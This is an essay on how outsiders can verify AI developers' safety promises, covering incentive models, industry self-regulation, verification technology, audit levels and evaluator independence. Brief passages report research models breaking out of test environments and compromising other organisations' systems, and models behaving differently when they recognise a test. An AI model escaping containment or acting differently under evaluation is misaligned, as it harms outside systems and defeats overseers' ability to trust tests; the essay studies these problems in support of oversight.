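1.5 × (share of users who adopt) × (share of regulators who enforce) ≥ 0.5.

If every user adopts, a third of regulators must enforce the rules for compliance to pay. But regulators have no reason to enforce them, because each receives funding of 4 whenever users adopt, whether or not it enforces, and enforcement costs it at least 0.5. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop complying, however severe the official penalty is. Users still adopt an unsafe system if it would be of some use to them, but they adopt nothing if it would harm them.

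In one of the two remedies modelled, the government pays regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This works for a while, but once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe developers return. In the model, this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

The other remedy is conditional trust. Users can see each regulator's record and adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules, so a lax regulator loses its funding. When all developers comply, a regulator gains by enforcing the rules if four times the share of users who adopt is greater than the cost of enforcement. At a cost of 0.5, that means more than one user in eight must adopt. At that cost, the simulations moved towards safe development, real enforcement and widespread adoption, even without the government's reward.

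When enforcement cost 5, it exceeded the funding it protected, and conditional trust no longer worked. Safe development never took hold if unsafe AI was harmful, and conditional trust reduced adoption if unsafe AI was mildly useful. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI. Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluations of these models are expensive and that evaluators compete with developers for staff and computing power. They suggest public funding and propose that regulators register their planned tests in advance so that outsiders can judge how thorough the tests were.

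The model assumes that users know regulators' records, but someone has to supply this information. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists, who can investigate or guess. A correct recommendation earns a commentator a reputational benefit, and a wrong one brings a loss. It follows from their payoffs that investigating pays when

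(share of users who listen) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (benefit + loss) ≥ cost of investigating.

The condition that makes investigating worthwhile resembles the one for keeping a promise. If most developers are honest, a guess about whether a developer kept its promise is usually right, so investigating is no longer worthwhile even when many people are listening.

### Users who stop checking

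Trust can weaken a developer's reasons to keep its word. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. There are five types of user. The first always adopts the developer's system, the second never does, and the third checks every round and stops using the system if it proves unsafe. The fourth checks closely until the developer has behaved well for three rounds, then checks a quarter of the time. The fifth gives up on a developer after three bad rounds and rarely checks again.

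Each sale earns a developer 4, and safety costs it 0.5 per round, so a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. If the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first of the ten rounds. If all users start out willing to adopt, safety is more profitable when more than about 11% of them check, so a minority of vigilant users can protect the rest even when the penalty is negligible.

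However, checking costs vigilant users money and gains them nothing when every developer is safe. Bashir and colleagues found that developers settled on safety when checks were cheap. When each check cost 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternated. At a cost of 1, users who never checked became dominant at first, developers exploited them, and adoption then collapsed. In a separate simulation, where users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safety persisted at somewhat higher checking costs because a few users kept checking.

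The model has three stable outcomes: nobody adopts unsafe AI, everybody adopts unsafe AI, or everybody adopts safe AI. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty is greater than the extra cost of safety, *c*. In the model, the penalty falls on every unsafe developer whether or not a user has checked. For a real developer, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, *qs*, would have to be greater than *c* if customers have stopped paying attention.

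If unsafe AI harms its users, nobody adopting AI is also a stable outcome, whatever the penalty. A market that starts with enough distrust can therefore remain without adopters even after the law has made cheating unprofitable. A developer's public commitment might help adoption begin, but the model doesn't include such commitments.

### How far the models have been tested

None of the three groups estimated its parameters from the behaviour of AI companies. Han and colleagues leave out regulators' incentives, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully capture the race between companies. Bashir and colleagues assume that all developers are alike and ignore that outsiders see only some incidents. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race. It lists as open questions how users' trust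 affects such races and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind, but did so less when the risk of losing everything was highest. This fits the claim that a larger *g* weakens restraint, though the players had much less at stake than a company does and no board or investors to answer to.

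Language models have also played these games, but the results are less informative and evidently a poor substitute for data on companies. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) assigned GPT-4o and Mistral Large the roles of users, developers and regulators. In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and compliant, but made Mistral's players distrustful and uncooperative. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that newer language models followed more extreme policies than people did in an AI race.

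### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

The chemical industry is a real test of what happens when *s* is close to zero. Public opinion of the American industry fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, and one code called for continuing reductions in waste and pollution.

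King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how weakly the promise was enforced. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outside check was required. The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. It could also limit penalties under a joint commitment among AI developers.

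King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of these firms were members in 1990. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they expected for its size and industry.

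Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. Total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about 2 for members.

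Dirtier firms may have joined to improve their reputations, just as a developer may promise dishonestly when there is no penalty. They may also have joined to learn from cleaner firms, or they may have reported their emissions more accurately. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the evidence for a harmful effect was weak, but a beneficial effect was unlikely.

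*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addressed the problem that members had chosen to join. It used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether the company would be a member. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but shouldn't directly change what the owner's plant in Louisiana emits. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the study estimated that membership changed a plant's toxic air pollution per employee by between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction is small compared with the 6% a year by which the average plant was improving anyway.

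Neither study shows that members broke their promises. The pollution code didn't say how large the reductions had to be, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Emissions were on public record, but nobody could use them to show a breach. Here *q* was low because the promise was vague, as are the developers' promises to test "as appropriate".

The nuclear industry's programme was more strongly enforced. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, reports that effective programmes tend to combine outside coercion with impartial checks. But the nuclear industry also had fewer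 companies and, because of regulation, less economic competition. Its members had less to gain by skimping on safety, so penalties alone might not work as well for AI developers in close competition.

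## What must outsiders be able to check?

A penalty for breaking a promise does little unless somebody can detect the breach. Detection is difficult here because the sentence "this model was independently tested before release" makes six claims at once:

- A test took place.
- It preceded the release.
- It covered the model that the developer released.
- The evaluator had enough access and time.
- Nobody filtered the results.
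- The developer acted on them.

The word "independently" adds a claim about who chose and paid the evaluator, which the next section covers. A reader who is 90% sure of each of the six claims, and treats them as unrelated, should be only 53% sure that all six are true.

### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Who can usually see it today |
|---|---|---|
| A test took place | A statement from a named evaluator | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes one |
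| It preceded the release | Dates of access; proof of when the evaluator finished its report | The developer and the evaluator |
| It covered the released model | A match between the tested and released versions | Anyone, if the weights are downloadable; otherwise the developer |
| Access and time were enough | A record of what the evaluator requested and what it received | The developer and the evaluator |
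| Nobody filtered the results | A complete list of tests, registered before the results were known | The developer |
| The developer acted on them | Records of the release decision; a retest after any changes | The developer |

Even the simplest claim can be hard to confirm, because the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluators were, as Brundage and colleagues note. Filtering is the hardest problem for an evaluator to rule out, because it can't know whether the developer also hired others and withheld their reports, like the developer in the earlier example with five evaluators.

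Outsiders know least about what happens after a test. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses public evidence to analyse how companies responded to evaluations. A company can change a safeguard because of an outside finding without announcing it, or announce a change it had already planned, so public evidence could understate or overstate the effect of evaluations.

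OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (August 2026), Holz credited the companies for reporting this but pointed out that people outside those labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. So if another developer has reported no such incident, outsiders can't tell whether one has occurred.

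### Llama 4 and the version that voters saw

LMArena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of those models (announcement preserved in Willison, 2025). The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

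Within days, LMArena said in a statement, which Willison also quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder (2025) reported that the customised version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena scored the unmodified Maverick, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A social media post quoted there put it in 32nd place.

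Meta's score was real, and Meta had mentioned an experimental version, but it misleadingly implied that the score applied to the product. Outsiders could expose this because anyone could download the released weights, so LMArena could test them the same way. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own servers, LMArena would have had to rely on Meta to supply the right version.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), citing a study of LMArena, reports that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the launch. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had the same standard error, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A developer could therefore release the exact variant that got the best score, so that its claim about model identity was true, and still mislead people about the model's quality.

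A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool, a looser filter or a change in which users are routed to which model can materially alter the potential for misuse. Sometimes even the developer doesn't notice a change. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a bug at Anthropic that stopped its models from choosing the most likely next word fragment and went undetected for weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to specify the version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse after a material change, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes are material.

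### Hashes and secure hardware

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one number in a model's weights gives a different one. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the weights it tested, anyone who downloads the model can check for a match. Hashes can also help establish dates. At almost no expense, an evaluator could publish the hash of its finished report the day before release and the report itself months later, and readers could confirm that nobody had edited it in between.

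A hash is less useful if the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer could publish the right hash and run a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside.

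In this design, the developer and the auditor first use the certificate to check that the environment is running code they have approved. The developer then sends in its model and the auditor sends in its test, both encrypted. The environment runs the test and signs a record linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This record goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another secure environment loads it only if its hash matches the record, and every answer comes with a certificate that links it to the audited model. Customers would no longer need to take the developer's word that a test took place or that they were using the tested model.

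The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected secure GPUs to lower the cost to as little as five times the usual amount, but users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

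By August 2026 the cost of computing had become a much smaller obstacle. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini model in which the evaluators couldn't see Google's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AISI had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined supplied the software for both tests.

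According to MINT Research's account of the technical report, the extra computing was below 5%. The larger expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review. AVERI knew and accepted that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Google's own services signed and verified the certificates, so a sceptic would still have to trust Google at that step. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to run on one GPU. It had been on sale for a year, so this was not a test before release. AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot was a real advance in protecting secrets during a test, but the public learned nothing from it about the model's safety.

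Developers may build the remaining parts for commercial reasons. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing secure hardware to keep customers' prompts private. The hardware's certificates could also show customers which model answered them. However, secure hardware doesn't guarantee that a whole service is secure. Miller also reports that a marketplace for AI models disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to detect leaks or misuse. According to Miller, one of the three apparently ran only on secure hardware.

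### Mathematical proofs and spot checks

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a hardware manufacturer. It shows mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. But these proofs are still far too slow for a full evaluation. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. For another system and a somewhat larger model, they estimate 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a single 2,000-token answer.

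Faster methods have other drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a proof that took 388 seconds with steps that take a few milliseconds. The developer commits to a record of the whole computation, then opens one path through it for inspection. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. It also has to include the weights along that path, so each check reveals a small part of the weights the developer wants to keep secret.

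*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that even a perfect standard proof shows only that some set of private weights would produce the given output. The developer could have made up trivial weights for the purpose. The proof therefore has to refer to a particular set of weights that an evaluator has tested.

Spot checks take much less computation. A tester can run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, but tiny rounding differences can change the text. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even with random choice switched off. Their own method, DiFR, runs both models with the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match, and DiFR measures how far the others depart from what the trusted copy would have produced. With 300 tokens,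 it could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly.

DiFR requires nothing extra from the developer, but the checker needs a trusted copy of the model. If the model is closed, the checker has to work inside the company or in a secure environment. An evaluator with such access could already use spot checks to confirm that customers were getting the tested version. It would still need documents and interviews to find a second evaluator's suppressed report or learn why executives approved a release.

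### What an auditor can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An auditor at a low level relies mainly on what the company provides, while an auditor at the highest level assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor can largely rule out | What could still be wrong |
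|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of testing through an API, with a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with some access to model internals, staff interviews and reruns of company tests | Careless practices; cherry-picked results; a mismatch between the audited and deployed models | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
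| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

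In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as achievable and the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

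An auditor at AAL-1 can confirm that a test took place, but relies on the company's statements for much else. Auditors start checking for a switched model or cherry-picked results at AAL-2. So if the best outside testing was only at AAL-1 at the start of 2026, an announcement that outsiders had tested a model gave the public little protection against what happened with Llama 4.

AAL-2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with AAL-1 as the minimum for the rest. They accept that a higher level may be appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Companies have such incentives in the intense race described in the previous section, so the developers with the most to gain from cheating would need an audit that nobody could yet perform.

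### How much access is enough?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes access levels and divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The levels describe what a developer provides and do not measure how far to trust an evaluation's conclusion.

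- AL1 is black-box access, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information. It might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and substantial information. It might suit a large jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access, which includes the model's full internal workings and the ability to retrain it, with comprehensive information. It might suit a release that depends on the result of the evaluation.

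Charnock and colleagues think these levels correspond to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The levels could make vague promises easier to compare. A developer that gives evaluators full access for three days and one that gives them an API for two months could both advertise "extensive access", though neither may be enough. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week to test it. The highest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale for time is more than 20 working days, which would let evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong.

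Giving outside evaluators more time with the finished model may still not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to see the models' internal workings.

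Apollo has also proposed that outsiders examine the training run. According to MINT Research, they would test intermediate versions of the model, inspect training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal. But it is right that if a developer says no intermediate version behaved deceptively, nobody can confirm this from the final version alone.

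### What a developer may keep secret

Verification conflicts with legitimate needs for secrecy. Developers want to protect their weights and methods, and even grey-box access can expose some of them. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and design. Evaluators need to keep their test questions from the developer, and both sides need to keep dangerous details from attackers.

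Financial auditors and safety inspectors face similar conflicts and manage them by giving different people different amounts of information. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board, its senior executives and in some cases regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redaction.

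Before anyone knows the results, the parties should agree on what the developer may remove from the report. Once a developer has seen a bad result, it has a reason to claim that the most damaging paragraph is commercially sensitive. The agreement should limit removals to narrow categories, such as trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and should not allow the developer to remove material because it is embarrassing. It should also require the developer to mark each removal where readers can see it.

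Developers should not be able to remove an evaluator's account of what it could not examine. A sentence such as "we asked for the training logs and did not receive them" reveals no trade secret, and without it readers may assume the evaluator looked everywhere and found nothing. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list its exclusions and the reasons for them, including denial of access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for full editorial control for evaluators and openness about their methods, findings, access and terms.

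METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how useful it can be for outsiders to know an investigation's scope. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the AI agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. Readers who know this can avoid treating the investigation as a finding that OpenAI's training was sound.

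Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should treat a company's refusal to give access as evidence against it if the company lacks an adequate justification, as they say auditors do under financial standards. This would discourage refusals. But developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse, such as privacy law or export controls, so the proposal also needs a fair way to decide whether a justification is adequate.

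### Why access is not evidence

After several developers promised to give evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results would be useful. Access lets an evaluator look for problems, but whether a favourable report is evidence of safety depends on how likely the evaluator was to report a problem if one existed.

In the earlier example, a pass raised the regulator's probability that the model was safe from 0.7 to 0.917. Suppose instead that the evaluator can access everything an employee can but runs a weaker test, which passes 90% of unsafe models instead of 20%. A pass then raises the probability only to 0.711. If the evaluator runs the better test but the developer can suppress any failure and substitute a favourable report, the regulator learns nothing from receiving a favourable one.

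Deep access is valuable because some tests are impossible without it and staff may behave more carefully when outsiders can look at their work. But a developer can grant deep access and still restrict which questions auditors may investigate. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company meet a commitment in form but not in substance. They want auditors to choose their own methods, change the scope when something unexpected appears, and document the work well enough for another auditor to repeat it.

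If an evaluator chose 20 of a company's safety tests at random, reran them on the release version and reported materially different results in three, a regulator would have evidence it could act on. An announcement that the evaluator spent six weeks inside the company describes only the evaluator's access.

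## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

"Third party" means only that the evaluator is a separate organisation from the developer. Even an evaluator that can see everything may have reasons to report less than it finds. If the developer chose it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, the evaluator could lose its next job by writing a harsh report, even if nobody asks it to soften its findings.

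### How an outsider can depend on a developer

Fees are the most obvious tie between an evaluator and the developer it tests. Suppose an evaluator expects four more jobs from a developer, each worth $100,000 in profit, and thinks an honest but harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. That report would cost it $200,000 on average. If a softened report had only a 10% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the evaluator more than $2 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

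Refusing fees doesn't remove the problem, because an evaluator that specializes in frontier models still can't work without access to them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. An evaluator in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer if it hopes to return.

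The choice of evaluator matters even if every candidate is honest. Some evaluators use more demanding tests than others, and a developer can hire the least demanding. The others will notice who gets the work and may relax their own tests. Control over publication has a similar effect, since an evaluator may leave out contentious findings if it knows the developer will review its draft.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also describes a "revolving door" of staff moving between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. One of his examples is the head of the standards organisation Guidelight, who was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and ran an AI programme at a philanthropic funder. Such a career may teach evaluators how developers work, but it also gives them friends, former colleagues and possible future employers in the companies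 they assess.

### Ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by debt issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

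In 2008, New York's attorney general agreed with the credit rating agencies that issuers must pay up front. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee after seeing a bad rating, but the issuer can still hire a different agency next time.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether a different arrangement would make auditors more truthful. A 1996 court order required high-risk factories there to submit a yearly audit, and each factory in the study chose and paid a certified private firm to do it.

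The system had strict rules. Auditors had to visit in three seasons, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports and close plants that failed to submit an audit. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

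The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
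- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants in the existing system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without attracting attention.

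| Measure | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where the reform applied. So better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the improvement.

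About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions.

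The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Truthful audits changed the behaviour of plants that risked these penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

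The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and would still gain from a reputation for leniency without assignment.

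### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since someone only has to collect the money and pay it out on fixed terms. Random assignment is harder because it needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the sample, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it could take. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, has twelve member organisations, and a team that specialises in biological weapons can't easily replace one that specialises in deception. An outside body might have only two or three suitable teams to choose from, but the developer would still be unable to pick the most lenient one.

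Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of frontier AI does. But the auditor may then grow too close to the client. They cite psychology researchers who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results show that incentives can still make a large difference, but the auditors they studied in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded evaluator may spend weeks working beside the people it is assessing.

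Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. Two people measuring the smoke from the same boiler with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent of either the measurement or the limit. A second team could expose invented or selectively reported results by rerunning the first team's tests on the same version of the model, but it couldn't tell whether the first team had chosen the right tests.

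An accuracy bonus could even do harm. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, an evaluator that found a dangerous capability the second team had missed would lose money for doing better work. It would be safer to pay evaluators for documenting their tests well enough for others to repeat them. The sampling would also have to change, because checking one in five evaluations works for hundreds of factories but could leave a developer with only a few major releases a year unchecked for a long time. Rechecking some of the tests in every evaluation would be better.

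### What a monopoly certifier would reveal

Having one trusted body certify every AI model, an obvious solution when there are so few evaluators, can fail even if that body never lies. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in 1999 with a model of a market in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. A certifier can learn the quality, and it announces in advance what it will charge and how much it will disclose.

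Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers with quality above 50 pay it, and the rest stay uncertified and sell at 25, their average quality. The certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market.

The certifier could instead issue a certificate that shows only that it has examined the product. If buyers assume that any uncertified product is worth 0, every seller needs the certificate. Certified products sell for the overall average of 50, so the certifier can charge every seller just under 50. It earns about four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing. In a version where some products are worth less than 0, the certifier reveals only whether a product passes a minimum standard.

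Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, yet Gujarat had dozens of competing auditors and got false reports. The two are compatible because everyone in Lizzeri's model knows each certifier's disclosure rule and the certifiers keep to it, whereas the regulator in Gujarat couldn't tell which auditors were inventing their readings. Competition helps if the public can see which evaluators are informative, but it rewards leniency if only the developer can. Whoever appoints an AI evaluator should therefore set a minimum for what the evaluator must publish, especially if the evaluator sells its certificates to developers.

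### The evaluators' own rules

In its September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum set minimum conditions for organisations that embed staff in AI companies. Frontier developers should not own or govern these organisations, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Developers should bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Developers should also protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that continues after an unflattering report.

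These conditions would let the developer choose the evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. The evaluator could then be in the same position as a rating agency that is paid up front and wants to be hired again.

The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1 (December 2025), requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and includes a checklist for each evaluation. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so an evaluator subject to the standard also leads the body that sets it.

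Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". In another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

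AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and in 2026 Goodfire became an assessor of OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. These examples establish ties that readers ought to know about, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding, so they don't fully support Bak-Coleman's description of such evaluations as "clearly captured".

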